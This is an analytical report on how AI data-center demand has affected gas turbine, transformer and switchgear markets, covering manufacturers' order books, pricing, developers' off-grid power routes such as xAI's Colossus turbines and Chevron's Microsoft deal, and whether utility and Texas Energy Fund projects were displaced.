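
In April 2026, GE Vernova disclosed that about 80 percent of its contracted gigawatts were with traditional customers and 20 percent explicitly supported data centers. It reported the same split in July, when it had about 100 customers in 26 countries. That works out to roughly 23 GW for data centers and 93 GW for traditional customers. The 93 GW alone would take more than four years to produce at the current rate.

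This is the best available evidence on whether AI companies are crowding utilities out of the turbine market, and on its face, it suggests they aren't. A year earlier, the head of GE Vernova's gas business, Eric Gray, had called data centers "probably one of the smaller slivers" of demand, according to Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025). About a third of the 21 GW of reservations, or 7 GW, were then connected to data centers.

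By March 2026, Strazik put data centers at 10 to 15 percent of firm orders and again about a third of reservations. Applied to the amounts at the end of 2025, those shares come to 4–6 GW of orders and 14 GW of reservations, or 22 to 25 percent of the two combined. He expected data centers to make up about a third of new orders in 2026, as those reservations became firm orders.

Yet data centers' share of the whole book didn't rise. Between December and June, the book grew by 33 GW, while data centers' part of it went from 18–20 GW to about 23 GW. The percentages are approximate, but even if "about 20 percent" meant 22.5, data centers would account for at most 8 GW of the increase. Most of the growth in GE Vernova's turbine contracts came from traditional customers, even though AI companies were spending at a record rate during those six months.

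The split depends on who signs the contract, which is an important weakness. When a regulated utility buys turbines to supply a data center, as Entergy plans to do for Meta, the manufacturer may well count the utility as a traditional customer. On the same call, Strazik first said the 20 percent was "explicitly supporting" data centers and later said it was "direct to the data centers". A utility plant built for one named campus fits the first description but not the second.

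If a quarter of the gigawatts held by traditional customers end up serving data centers, data centers' real share is 40 percent. The actual fraction is unknown, but the IEA found that many turbine orders come from US states with a lot of data-center load, which suggests that it isn't small. When a utility's order serves data centers, the utility holds the slot, but its other customers may get little of the electricity.

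The traditional group also includes many buyers outside the United States. GE Vernova has more than 10 GW of its larger turbines running or under contract in Taiwan, and it reports strong demand from Saudi Arabia and new contracts in Qatar, Brazil and Vietnam. A small utility in Ohio is competing with these buyers as well as with Meta.

The split also doesn't show when each group's turbines will arrive. Firm orders generally come earlier in the schedule than reservations, and traditional customers held 85 to 90 percent of firm orders at the end of 2025, so they probably have most of the deliveries for the next two or three years. Data centers have a larger share of later deliveries, so any squeeze on utilities should be worse for plants due around 2030 than for those due in 2028.

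There was no clear change in the autumn. ServerNews reports about 100 buyers in 25 countries, 20 percent of them data-center operators. Taken literally, that is a share of customers, but it is more likely a loose restatement of the July split, which was in gigawatts.

### Why the highest offer doesn't simply win

A developer that gains thousands of dollars per kilowatt from an extra year of power could pay double for a turbine and still profit. GE Vernova doesn't try to collect all of that gain, mainly because selling turbines is only part of its business. In June, its backlog included $88 billion of equipment and $88 billion of services, and services brought in about 45 percent of its 2025 revenue.

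Its large HA turbines, which make up more than half of the gigawatts under contract, need a major overhaul about every four years when they run continuously, so a customer that will run one for decades is worth much more than the purchase price. This favors buyers that plan long, heavy use, but not necessarily utilities, since Strazik says that customers in general are planning on 20 years of it. It disadvantages a developer that will run turbines for three years until its grid connection arrives and then keep them as backup.

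Future overhauls will also use some of this production capacity. About 130 of GE Vernova's HA units are running today, and about 325 are in service or under contract. The company expects that by the mid-2030s it will need part of its planned 30 GW a year for parts and overhauls. This demand makes expansion less risky for GE Vernova, but it will eventually leave less of the new capacity for new plants.

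Turbine makers also remember the last similar boom, around 2000, when American developers ordered huge numbers of gas turbines before orders collapsed. A manufacturer that charges as much as it can in a boom may lose its longest-standing customers to competitors when demand falls and it needs them most.

GE Vernova seems to take this risk seriously, judging by its negotiations over framework agreements, in which a customer commits to buy a certain volume over several years. In April, it described talks about commitments covering roughly 2030 to 2035 "at today's pricing". A company sure of rising prices would have little reason to fix them so far ahead. GE Vernova was offering to give up possible profits in exchange for knowing how many turbines it would sell.

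GE Vernova had not closed any of these deals by then. Customers, including hyperscalers, kept buying turbines individually, or "by the drink", as Strazik put it. He blamed the delay partly on attempts to add electrical equipment to the agreements. Customers may also be reluctant to commit to 2035 when they don't know how much computing they will need in 2029. AI companies had reserved many individual turbines, but they had not reserved a block of GE Vernova's factory capacity for the early 2030s.

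Manufacturers also consider a buyer's credit. After the deposit, the buyer still owes 75 to 80 percent of the price, due while the turbine is being built for a project that may not earn anything for years. Utilities and the richest technology companies are safe credit risks. A data-center landlord whose only tenant is a young AI company is a worse one, however high its offer, because if it cancelled in a falling market, the manufacturer would have to resell the turbine for less.

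### What buyers pay for a better place

The evidence on prices mixes the general rise in turbine prices, which every new customer pays, with a premium for speed, which is the extra one buyer pays to get a turbine earlier than another buyer who signs on the same day. There is plenty of evidence for the general rise but surprisingly little for the premium.

In March, Strazik said that the turbines in GE Vernova's reservations cost 10 to 20 percentage points more, on average, than those already on order. The reservations are mostly newer contracts for later delivery. The gap is better understood as the result of signing late than as a premium for speed, since a speed premium should make later turbines cheaper.

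Higher prices reached the order book with a delay. Orders in the first quarter of 2026 cost about the same per kilowatt as those in the last quarter of 2025. As reservations converted to orders, the average for the first half of 2026 rose to more than 20 percent above the level in the last quarter of 2025. GE Vernova attributed part of the second quarter's increase to a different mix of products, with more small aeroderivative turbines and more of the extra equipment for combined-cycle plants. The price of a given turbine therefore rose by less than the average.

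By October, the company expected its average price per kilowatt for 2026 to be almost 50 percent above the 2025 average, ServerNews reports. If 2026 prices are about 20 percent above late-2025 prices, then late-2025 prices must have been about 25 percent above that year's average. A utility that spent twelve months of this period getting approval could easily have paid a quarter or a third more for the same machine, even if no data center was bidding against it for the slot.

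Data-center buyers probably pay slightly more than traditional ones, but signing later is enough to explain the difference. At the end of 2025, about three-quarters of the gigawatts they had booked were reservations rather than firm orders, compared with 45 percent for traditional customers. If reservations cost 10 to 20 percent more than firm orders, and both types of customer paid the same price for the same kind of contract, the average data-center customer would pay 3 to 5 percent more, a tiny fraction of the premium it could afford.

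The main evidence of a true speed premium is still Siemens Energy's statement that its data-center customers pay one, though the company gave no amount. That seems slightly at odds with customers passing over GE Vernova's 2029 slots, but both can be true if only some projects are ready to use a turbine early. A developer with a site, a gas supply and a contractor might pay a great deal for a 2028 slot that most buyers would have no use for.

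Buyers also pay for speed by choosing different machines. GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative turbines in the second quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. These turbines cost more per kilowatt than heavy-duty units, but Strazik said they might ship two years sooner and need about six months on site to start working, compared with 18 months for a heavy-duty unit. A customer that buys one to use until its heavy-duty turbine arrives is paying for speed, even if both machines are sold at the ordinary price.

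The company shipped 16 aeroderivatives in that quarter, so it was selling them almost four times as fast as it was delivering them. If that continues, the faster option will soon have a long queue too.

### Transformers and switchgear

At GE Vernova, data centers account for a much larger share of orders for electrical equipment than for turbines. The company's electrification business, which sells transformers, switchgear and whole substations, took $600 million of orders from hyperscale data centers in 2024 and $900 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Utility Dive. In the first half of 2026, data centers accounted for $5.1 billion of the business's orders of about $13.4 billion, or 38 percent, and in the second quarter their share was 43 percent.

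That is roughly twice data centers' share of turbine contracts, though this figure is in dollars and covers six months of orders, while the turbine figure is in gigawatts and covers the whole order book. The difference is still plausible, because a data center needs a substation whether it gets its electricity from the grid or makes its own, and a developer that leaves the power plant to a utility often buys the equipment on its own side of the connection. Utilities are therefore more likely to compete directly with AI companies for transformers than for turbines.

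AI companies can also easily afford these prices. GE Vernova sells about $200–300 million of electrical equipment for each gigawatt of data center, mostly for the substation outside the building. This is about half a percent of the $50 billion that Nvidia estimates a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs.

Transformer makers reportedly ask for about 20 percent more to hold a delivery date. On a $30 million transformer that serves 300 MW, the extra $6 million comes to $20 per kilowatt, which is less than half a day's rental income from the chips the transformer powers. A large utility can also absorb this premium, but it may be a serious problem for a small cooperative that has to replace a failed transformer.

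Framework agreements protect utilities by keeping many transformers from being offered to newcomers. Under such an agreement, the customer and the manufacturer settle designs, expected volumes and a pricing method for several years, and the customer then orders individual units as it needs them. This suits utilities, which replace similar equipment every year and can predict much of what they will need. A newcomer, however rich, can bid only for capacity the agreements don't cover.

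Published backlogs can leave out capacity reserved under framework agreements. Prolec GE, a leading North American transformer maker, had a backlog of about $4 billion in mid-2025, plus further framework agreements, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *GE Vernova Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. By April 2026, the backlog had grown to $5 billion, or about 20 months of sales at $3 billion a year. A new customer could wait longer than 20 months, because some of Prolec GE's future output is reserved for framework customers who haven't placed their orders yet.

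Utilities probably hold most of these agreements. Data centers made up 10 percent of Prolec's sales in 2024 and were on course for 20 percent in 2025, according to Briefs, an investor newsletter. Customers ordered that equipment a year or more earlier, so data centers' share of new orders is likely to be higher. Hyperscalers are also well placed to sign agreements, since they build many similar campuses and can decide where each transformer goes after buying it. As they sign more, the agreements that protect utilities cover a smaller share of the factory's capacity.

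Manufacturers can often increase production of electrical equipment fairly quickly, which is an advantage over turbines. GE Vernova shipped about 9,000 units of air-insulated switchgear in 2025 and planned to ship about 10,500 in 2026, an increase of 17 percent, by adding shifts and automation in existing factories. The company also reports that a single redesign of how workers assemble transformer tanks at Prolec raised output at that step by nearly 40 percent, though total transformer output may not rise as much because other steps may be slower.

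Part of the American transformer shortage was contractual. Until February 2026, GE Vernova owned only half of Prolec, and the joint venture had the exclusive right to sell the partners' transformers in North America, so GE Vernova's factories in countries such as Turkey and Indonesia couldn't sell there. After GE Vernova bought the other half for $5.3 billion, it took $800 million of US orders for those factories by the end of June, equal to more than a quarter of Prolec's yearly sales. Most of the extra transformers should arrive in 2027 and 2028, and Strazik warned that the overseas factories have a limited number of open production slots.

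Buying a competitor or a supplier doesn't create capacity by itself. GE Vernova's $9 billion purchase of Trench Group, which makes high-voltage grid equipment, won't close until late 2027, Phillips reports, and the purchase itself adds no factories. The Prolec deal helped American buyers because it removed a restriction on who could sell to them. Some of the transformers they can now buy would otherwise have gone to utilities in other countries, which now have to wait longer or find another supplier.

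## How AI developers obtain equipment outside the ordinary queue

The first two buildings of the Stargate campus in Abilene needed more electricity than the local grid could supply. The utility had approved about 200 MW, while the cloud company Oracle wanted up to 300 MW at the site. Crusoe, the data-center company that built the campus, installed ten 30 MW aeroderivative turbines, according to Good (2026). The turbines were a primary source of power in January 2026, and Crusoe planned to keep them as backup once more grid power was available.

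No one could have opened a heavy-duty gas plant on that schedule. Crusoe bought smaller machines straight from the factory. Other developers take over turbines that a partner reserved, bring in equipment from the oilfields, or have a utility order a plant for them. These routes differ in how much equipment they take from other buyers.

### Buying from the manufacturer

Crusoe ordered ten aeroderivative gas turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, almost 1 GW in all, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova Delivers 29 LM2500XPRESS Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Packages*. If the ten at Abilene came from the first order, they were running within about 13 months of being ordered. At the IEA's assumed cost of $2,500 per kilowatt for small turbines, all 29 would cost about $2.5 billion.

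The later batch is probably for Goodnight, another Crusoe campus in Texas. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect the 19 turbines to provide about 665 MW there.

Power companies also place such orders for data centers they plan to supply. Twenty20 Energy ordered ten turbines from Baker Hughes, enough for up to 250 MW, for projects in Georgia and Texas. Deliveries start in 2027, according to JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes’ Attention on Data Centers*.

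A factory order takes a production slot that another buyer could have had. For aeroderivative turbines, that buyer might be an oil company or a utility that wants a plant for peak hours. Over several years, such orders can also pay for more production. Baker Hughes has doubled its three-year target for data-center orders to $3 billion, though a sales target doesn't show that the company will build more turbines.

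Developers that want grid power have a different reason to buy equipment, which is to avoid waiting for the utility to get it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise a data center 500 MW for 2027, then say they can't deliver it until 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers won't arrive in time. A developer with its own place in a transformer maker's schedule could in principle buy the missing transformer to the utility's specification and hand it over for installation.

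It isn't clear how often developers obtain equipment outside the ordinary queue, and doing so would help only when missing equipment is causing the delay. A spare transformer doesn't help if the utility must first rebuild a line fifty miles away, or if it won't accept a design that its crews don't know how to maintain.

If the developer uses its own slot, the effect on the utility's other customers could be mild, because the utility can keep the transformers due under its framework agreement for them. The developer would instead displace whichever buyer would have had that slot, perhaps a utility in another state.

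### The turbines behind Chevron's deal with Microsoft

Joulent, the power-development arm of the investment firm Engine No. 1, secured turbines and high-voltage equipment for data centers long before it had a customer. Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026) quotes Joulent's chief financial officer calling this "critical" to winning Microsoft as a customer. The resulting plant, Project Kilby in West Texas, should supply 2.67 GW to a Microsoft data center.

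Chevron (2025) announced the seven large GE Vernova turbines on January 28, 2025, 17 months before Microsoft signed the contract. At the time, Chevron and Engine No. 1 held a slot reservation, not a firm order, so Global Data Center Hub's account that Chevron ordered the turbines roughly two years before Microsoft signed is slightly off. The reservation may be somewhat older than the announcement, because Business Wire reports that Engine No. 1 developed Joulent over three years in collaboration with GE Vernova. A partner that works this closely with the manufacturer may hear about open slots before other buyers.

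In January 2025 the partners planned to build up to 4 GW at data centers in the Southeast, Midwest and West, but they had neither a site nor a customer. Later that year, Data Center Dynamics reported that a joint venture between Engine No. 1 and Crusoe would get the entire output of the same seven turbines and offer it to hyperscalers. By November, Chevron had chosen West Texas and was in exclusive talks with a user it didn't name, according to Bloomberg's *Chevron Picks Texas for First AI Data Center Power Project* (2025). *Microsoft and Chevron enter exclusivity deal* (Blum, 2026) identified the user as Microsoft in April 2026, and the companies signed a 20-year contract in June. Chevron's announcement of the contract doesn't mention Crusoe, whose claim on the turbines had apparently lapsed or moved to other machines.

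Holding the slots didn't keep the project on schedule. In March 2025, Chevron expected the first turbines to arrive in 2026 and produce power in late 2027, according to S&P Global. In November it still expected to start in 2027, and planned to make its final investment decision early in 2026. By June 2026, it had moved first power to 2028 and the decision to the end of the year (Chevron, 2026), so Microsoft had signed for electricity from a plant that Chevron had not yet fully committed to build. The plant won't reach full output until 2031, according to *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* (Blum, 2026).

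It isn't clear how much of the 2.67 GW depends on spare machines. S&P Global rated the turbines at 550 MW each, or 3.85 GW for seven, 44 percent more than Microsoft contracted for. Chevron will also install some smaller turbines made by a Caterpillar subsidiary. Either the plant will have a lot of spare capacity, or it will run some of the big turbines without the steam stage they need to reach 550 MW.

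Chevron and Engine No. 1 had already taken turbines away from utilities by January 2025, when they reserved seven large machines for data centers that no one had yet agreed to build. Microsoft's contract in June 2026 therefore didn't take a turbine from any utility. If anyone lost out when Microsoft signed, it was probably another technology company that Crusoe would have supplied. A count of utilities outbid in 2026 would miss this case, even though Chevron reserved the turbines because it expected demand from AI.

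This route is limited mainly because few companies hold large, uncommitted reservations, and those companies know how valuable the reservations are. Chevron says it is aiming for returns in the mid-teens. It also contributes land and its own gas, whereas a technology company with a turbine but no pipeline would still need a gas supply. West Texas produces a lot of gas and has little local demand for power.

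### What exists at Amazon's site in West Texas

Amazon has acquired the site of a whole project, GW Ranch, about 30 miles from Kilby, and plans to buy power from a gas plant there, according to Thomas (2026), in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*. Pacifico Energy, which started the project, is developing the plant, and Amazon has confirmed that it is financing the work, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centers*.

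The widely reported size of about 7.6 GW is the combined maximum rating of the 35 turbines in the air permit. The same permit lists a delivered output of 5 GW, so the plant would have 1.53 GW of turbines for each gigawatt it supplies. This ratio is in the middle of the IEA's range for a site that generates all its own power.

| Part of the project | Status in early August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Land | Amazon has acquired the site, and clearing has begun |
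| Gas plant | Texas issued an air permit in January 2026 |
| 35 turbines | Listed in the permit, which is not evidence of an order |
| Data-center buildings | Amazon has filed state construction permits for three |
| Solar panels and batteries | Pacifico plans up to 750 MW and 1.8 GW |
| Grid connection | Amazon plans one later and gives no date |

The plant's opening date depends mainly on when Pacifico reserved the turbines, if it has. They average about 219 MW, so at least some must be heavy-duty machines, which take about five years to enter service if ordered today. If Pacifico reserved them in 2024 or 2025, the plant could start producing power before 2030. Otherwise, the main power plant on Amazon's permitted site can't open until the early 2030s unless Amazon switches to smaller units. An order for all 35 turbines would take 13 to 15 percent of what the leading manufacturers can build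 in a year.

Amazon is also using existing power plants. It has a 20-year contract for 1,200 MW from the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, with deliveries rising to the full amount by 2032. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count about 2.9 GW of announced deals in which Texas data centers would sit beside existing plants and use their output. A developer that does this needs no new turbine. But the grid loses that electricity, and if another company has to build a gas plant to replace it, that company joins the turbine queue instead. Texas regulators can reject such deals or require the data center to cut its use in an emergency.

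### Small turbines at the Colossus sites

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has shown how quickly a developer can build a large power supply from small machines. Its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, began operating in mid-2024 with an 8 MW grid connection and a dozen or so gas turbines. The whole project took 122 days, according to Latitude Media. The site later had 100,000 GPUs, which would draw about 131 MW in Newkirk and colleagues' model, so the original grid connection could have run about 6 percent of them.

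xAI repeated the method on a much larger scale for Colossus 2, where it trains its Grok models. The computers are in Memphis and the main power site is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The civil-rights organization NAACP, which is suing xAI over the turbines, says the company began installing them in August 2025. By April 2026 there were at least 27, with a capacity of at least 495 MW, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

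The true number of turbines was soon much higher. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported 59, based on regulators' emails. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, reports 69 temporary turbines in July, in a plant with a capacity of about 1,775 MW. SpaceX assembled nearly 1.8 GW of generation in about a year, when a new order for heavy-duty turbines would have taken around five years.

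Oilfield service companies own small turbines and engines that power drilling sites, and Good reports that the companies are moving this equipment across Texas to data centers. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies told Good why this appeals to the companies: "You just sell the equipment at higher prices and get longer." A Barclays analyst said in January 2026 that these companies could have a data center running that year or the next.

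Moving an idle turbine from an oilfield to a data center uses equipment that was sitting unused. If the turbine was already in use, the driller has to find another source of power, and utilities that rent portable units during emergencies may find fewer available. Nobody publishes how much of the equipment was idle, though the owners' interest in longer rentals suggests that much of it used to sit unused between jobs.

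### Permits and the lawsuit

xAI also saved time by starting without air permits. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines were exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP sued in April 2026, arguing that federal clean-air law required permits anyway. By its estimate, reported by Stan, the turbines could release roughly 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides every year.

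On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She found that the state had told xAI its position, but that this position did not bind the court. She also found that the plant was not a mobile source, so a company that wants to copy xAI's approach can no longer count on avoiding permits by putting a power plant on wheels. The case continues, and the court has not yet decided on penalties or pollution controls.

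The suit seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each turbine as one violation on every day of a year and imposed the maximum, which would be unusually harsh, the penalty would be $45 million per turbine. The turbines in the complaint average about 18 MW, so this comes to about $2,500 per kilowatt. A kilowatt of H100s rents for about $16,000 a year, so the developer's revenue would still exceed the penalty. But if the developer kept only a quarter of the rent after other costs, the penalty would take more than half of that quarter.

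An order to shut down the turbines would cost far more, because the chips would sit idle. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security, but the court refused in October. A small cooperative that ran unpermitted turbines would be unlikely to get that kind of federal support.

A permit can take less than six months. The application for GW Ranch dates from August 2025, and Texas approved it in January 2026. A wait of that length still matters to a company with chips already in the building, since the lost rent would be about $8,000 per kilowatt, but much less to a company that must wait years for its turbines and can apply in the meantime.

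The developer's calculation leaves out harm to neighbors. Gaffney describes a constant drone in nearby homes, which a $7 million sound wall does little to reduce. Local opposition can delay approval of the next site even if it doesn't stop the current one.

### Fuel, spare units and lower standards of reliability

Small turbines also use more gas. In *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, Pomerantz (2026) blames the shortage of efficient combined-cycle plants for the use of machines meant to run only at peak times. These machines produce more pollution when they run around the clock.

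The cost of extra fuel hardly affects the developer's decision. Suppose a small turbine needs 9.5 million British thermal units of gas per megawatt-hour, a combined-cycle plant needs 6.5 million, and gas costs $4 per million. The small turbine then costs $12 more per megawatt-hour to run, or about $105 per kilowatt over a year. That is under 1 percent of the rent from the chips. A utility that sells electricity at $90 per megawatt-hour would spend 13 percent of its revenue on the same extra fuel. This is one reason AI developers buy machines that power companies wouldn't want to run all day.

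Getting the fuel to the site can be harder than paying for it. A gigawatt of small turbines would burn about 230 billion Btu of gas a day on the same assumptions, so a campus far from a large pipeline may have to wait for one to be built. Chevron avoids much of this problem by building beside its own gas supply. A developer that chooses a site for its gas supply must accept whatever grid, water and labor are available there.

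Reliability is the more expensive problem. On the grid, many power plants back each other up. Grid operators commonly require 15 to 20 percent more installed capacity than peak demand, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, while the IEA estimates that an off-grid campus needs 30 to 70 percent more. An off-grid site therefore takes more turbines off the market than a grid-connected site with the same amount of computing.

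AI companies have started to reduce this requirement by accepting more interruptions. Many of the AI data centers that Meta builds for itself aim for 99 percent availability and have no backup generators. At that standard, a site can lose power for 88 hours a year, compared with about five minutes under the traditional standard of 99.999 percent.

Meta's choice makes economic sense, at least at ordinary rents. Backup generators cost about $1,000 per kilowatt. If they raise availability from 99 to 99.9 percent, they prevent about 79 hours of downtime a year, worth roughly $144 of rent per kilowatt. Recovering their cost would take seven years at that rent, or about two and a half at the price Google pays SpaceX. An outage can also erase the work a training run has done since it last saved its progress, so the benefit of backup is somewhat larger than the rent saved.

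Lower reliability standards have the same effect on the market as building more turbines. If a site can run on 1.3 GW of turbines per gigawatt of computing instead of 1.7, the same turbines can support 31 percent more computing. This is the only measure developers can take that leaves more equipment for other buyers. Utilities can't easily do the same, because hospitals and households don't accept 88 hours without power.

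### Whether the smaller machines are sold out too

The best-known small turbines, such as GE Vernova's aeroderivatives, have long order queues. A developer that wants the kind of turbine Crusoe got in 2025 may now have to wait until 2028 or later.

Equipment from manufacturers other than GE Vernova and Siemens is easier to get. Twenty20 Energy ordered turbines from Baker Hughes in 2026 and expects the first in 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report strong sales for engine makers such as Bergen and Wärtsilä and for Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction. They conclude that getting around the limited capacity of GE Vernova and Siemens "proved far easier than many had feared". They also report a sharp rise in the number of second-hand turbines available and warn that turbine orders may be near a temporary peak.

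They sell research to investors in these companies, so they have some interest in finding a large new market, but their account fits what developers have done. A particular manufacturer's model may be sold out, but a company that will accept an engine, a fuel cell or a used turbine has a good chance of finding something within two years. It then has to maintain a mixture of machines, and its site may be harder to finance.

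How much a purchase affects other buyers depends on the machine. Fuel cells come from factories that never made turbines, so a developer that buys one adds to the total supply of generators. Developers that buy engines compete more directly with other buyers, who need them for uses such as ships and small power plants. A second-hand turbine may come from a cancelled project, in which case the sale puts unused equipment to work, or from an owner who got a better offer than the local utility could make.

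The easy availability may not last. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect data centers to buy more than 50 GW of on-site power equipment a year by 2029, about as much as the leading turbine makers can produce annually today. Thomas counts nearly 60 on-site gas projects, totaling 90 GW, that developers have announced since the start of 2025. Many will never open, but if even half go ahead at around the same time, the makers of small generators will need much larger factories.

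Used equipment could ease the shortage somewhat. Most off-grid sites plan to connect to the grid eventually, and their owners can then move the generators elsewhere or sell them. At Abilene, though, Crusoe intends to keep its turbines as backup. If others do the same, generators bought for temporary use could stay off the market for years, even though they would run for only a few hours at a time.

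### A utility that orders for one customer

A developer can avoid owning generators by asking a utility to build a plant for it. The utility seeks approval from its regulators, orders the turbines and recovers the cost through a long contract with the developer. Meta is doing this in Louisiana, where Entergy announced its deal to supply the company in March 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe Meta's Hyperion campus there as built around dedicated, utility-scale gas plants.

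A utility's combined-cycle plant burns less gas per unit of electricity than a collection of small turbines. If the plant is connected to the grid, other plants can replace its output when it breaks down, so the campus needs fewer spare machines of its own. But a utility's order for a new plant takes manufacturing slots that another buyer could have had.

A developer that relies on a utility for power gives up control over the schedule. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that utilities often ask data centers for large deposits, letters of credit or a promise to pay for power whether or not they use it. Switch, a data-center company, arranged a multibillion-dollar credit facility in 2026 to back such commitments. In many cases the utility pays no penalty if it delivers the power late. A developer that expects a year's delay to lose it thousands of dollars per kilowatt may prefer a less efficient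 plant that it controls.

Contract terms can greatly affect the utility's other customers, who often can't see them. Pomerantz, a critic of investor-owned utilities, reports that Alabama Power blacked out every key number in the data-center contracts it filed with regulators. The utility also proposed that future contracts take effect after 45 days unless regulators object. If a developer's contract ends before the plant is paid off, the utility has to find other users for the electricity or ask its other customers to pay the rest of the plant's cost.

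## Which utility and renewable projects are displaced

When Chevron and Engine No. 1 reserved seven large turbines for data centers, they probably pushed another buyer to a later delivery date. Nobody has identified that buyer, and it may not know it was displaced, because manufacturers have little reason to tell a customer who got the delivery slot it wanted.

A data center displaces another project if it takes equipment the project would otherwise have had, and the project slips, shrinks or dies as a result. To prove a case, one has to show that:

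1. the project needed the same equipment, or something the same factory could have built in that slot;
2. a data center, or a company supplying one, took the equipment or the delivery date; and
3. the project would otherwise have gone ahead.

Many delays fail the second condition because their cause affects both utilities and data centers. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer of the special steel in transformer cores, as Foley & Lardner points out. If a shortage of that steel delays both a utility's transformer and a data center's, neither buyer has displaced the other. Utilities also compete with each other, because they are replacing old equipment and strengthening lines against storms at the same time.

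Higher equipment prices alone don't count as displacement, because a utility may pay 20 percent more and still open its plant on time. If the higher price makes the utility abandon the plant, that can count as displacement, provided that AI demand caused the increase and the utility would have built the plant at the old price.

Data centers almost certainly displace some other buyers. Factories can make only so many turbines for delivery in 2027, so each one that goes to a data center is unavailable to another customer. It is much harder to show which customers went without.

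### Gas plants that left the Texas Energy Fund

The evidence from Texas is unusually good because companies had to tell state regulators in writing why their plants were late. The Texas Energy Fund makes low-interest loans for new gas plants, and in August 2024 regulators picked 17 projects totaling 9.7 GW. By early November 2025, at least eight projects, with about 35 percent of the proposed capacity, had withdrawn, according to Latitude Media's *How the data center boom brought down the Texas Energy Fund*.

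RTO Insider's *Howard Energy Partners* (2025) reports that two companies blamed equipment procurement. They appear to be Howard and the French energy company Engie. Engie had planned Perseus, a 930 MW plant for hours of peak demand. According to Latitude Media's *Engie’s pulled project highlights the worsening economics of gas*, Engie wrote that "equipment procurement constraints, among other factors" would make it miss the December 2025 deadline for the first loan payments.

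Engie didn't identify a buyer that got the equipment instead. Doug Lewin, who writes a newsletter on Texas power, argues in the same article that batteries serve the peak power market better than gas plants do, so Perseus might have struggled even with its turbines. Engie gave up only the loan. Regulators later extended the deadline for at least ten other projects, according to Latitude Media's *The Texas Energy Fund's first projects are coming online*, so Engie might have been able to stay in the program if it had waited.

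The other withdrawals with known reasons seem to have had causes other than equipment. Constellation Energy blamed the uncertain timing of an air permit, and WattBridge expected low returns from its four plants, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group. Their projects total almost 2 GW (Insurance Journal, 2025), about twice the size of Perseus. Expensive turbines may have contributed to WattBridge's low expected returns, but the company told regulators that it would keep evaluating the plants with other financing.

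Projects that stayed in the program provide better evidence. By early November 2025, the developers of at least a dozen had asked for more time, and Latitude Media reports that in their filings they blamed data-center demand for making turbines scarcer and more expensive. Nightpeak Energy asked for an extension to the end of 2027 for two projects, citing difficulty getting turbines. In August 2025, Lewin told The Texas Tribune (*Texas’ $7.2 billion loan program for gas power plants*, 2025) that a newly ordered turbine probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, and then only for a buyer willing to pay a premium.

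Nightpeak comes closest to meeting the test, because it still wanted to build and the filings connect the shortage to data centers. But it was asking regulators for leniency, which gave it a reason to blame the market.

NRG Energy's experience suggests that already having turbines was a large advantage. NRG had its turbines on site when it got a loan in September 2025 for a plant costing about $800 per kilowatt, at a time when most new projects cost nearly $2,500. It had also applied for a grid connection in 2022, so the turbines weren't its only advantage.

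Data centers may also have saved some Texas plants. Many of the projects in the program are meant to supply them. Rockland Capital told regulators that expected power prices were too low to justify its 340 MW plant, and it was looking for a long-term buyer, which would probably be a data center. By 2026, some developers could finance their plants without the state's help, so a project that leaves the program may be doing well.

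### Regulated and rural utilities

Large utilities elsewhere have mostly kept their plans and paid more. The energy research group RMI found that 104 utilities serving just over half of US demand planned at the end of 2021 to build just under 25 GW of gas plants through 2030. By the end of 2024, they planned to build over 45 GW. Plans are easy to make, and RMI warns that utilities without turbines will face delays, but utilities that no longer expected to get turbines would be unlikely to have added so much.

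RMI uses Duke Energy's planned Cayuga plant in Indiana as an example of how the price when a utility signs a contract can exceed the price it assumed when it chose to build. The latest estimate for the plant is $2,340 per kilowatt. Duke's customers may pay for the shortage for decades, but the higher price doesn't show that Duke lost turbines to a data center.

Small utilities have fewer ways to protect themselves. In Reuters' *US power companies scramble to secure equipment* (2026), an official of the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association said long-term supply agreements help less if a utility lacks scale. A cooperative that buys one large transformer every few years can't promise a manufacturer many orders, and it can't move a spare from another project if its order is late.

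The same article describes Roseville Electric, a small California utility that used to buy equipment about a year ahead. It now buys three years ahead, and five for large transformers. About three-quarters of the bids it gets now come from abroad, and its chief executive says that American suppliers typically quote longer waits and higher prices. Roseville must commit money to projects much earlier and know what it will need in 2031. A utility whose only transformer fails unexpectedly can't plan ahead like this, so rural customers are probably most exposed when equipment needs emergency replacement.

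Rayburn Electric, the only cooperative Latitude Media mentions among the Texas projects asking for more time, cited contractors, environmental permits and its grid connection, not the loss of a turbine.

### Solar, wind and storage

Renewable developers face longer waits for transformers and breakers. The average wait for a generator step-up transformer rose from 143 weeks in 2024 to more than 160 in early 2026, according to figures that Ben Boucher, an analyst at Wood Mackenzie, gave Reuters. His figures also show the wait for a high-voltage breaker rising from 77 weeks in 2023 to 125 in late 2025. That 2023 figure is about half the 151 weeks that Wood Mackenzie published for the end of that year, so the two averages probably cover different breakers or different months.

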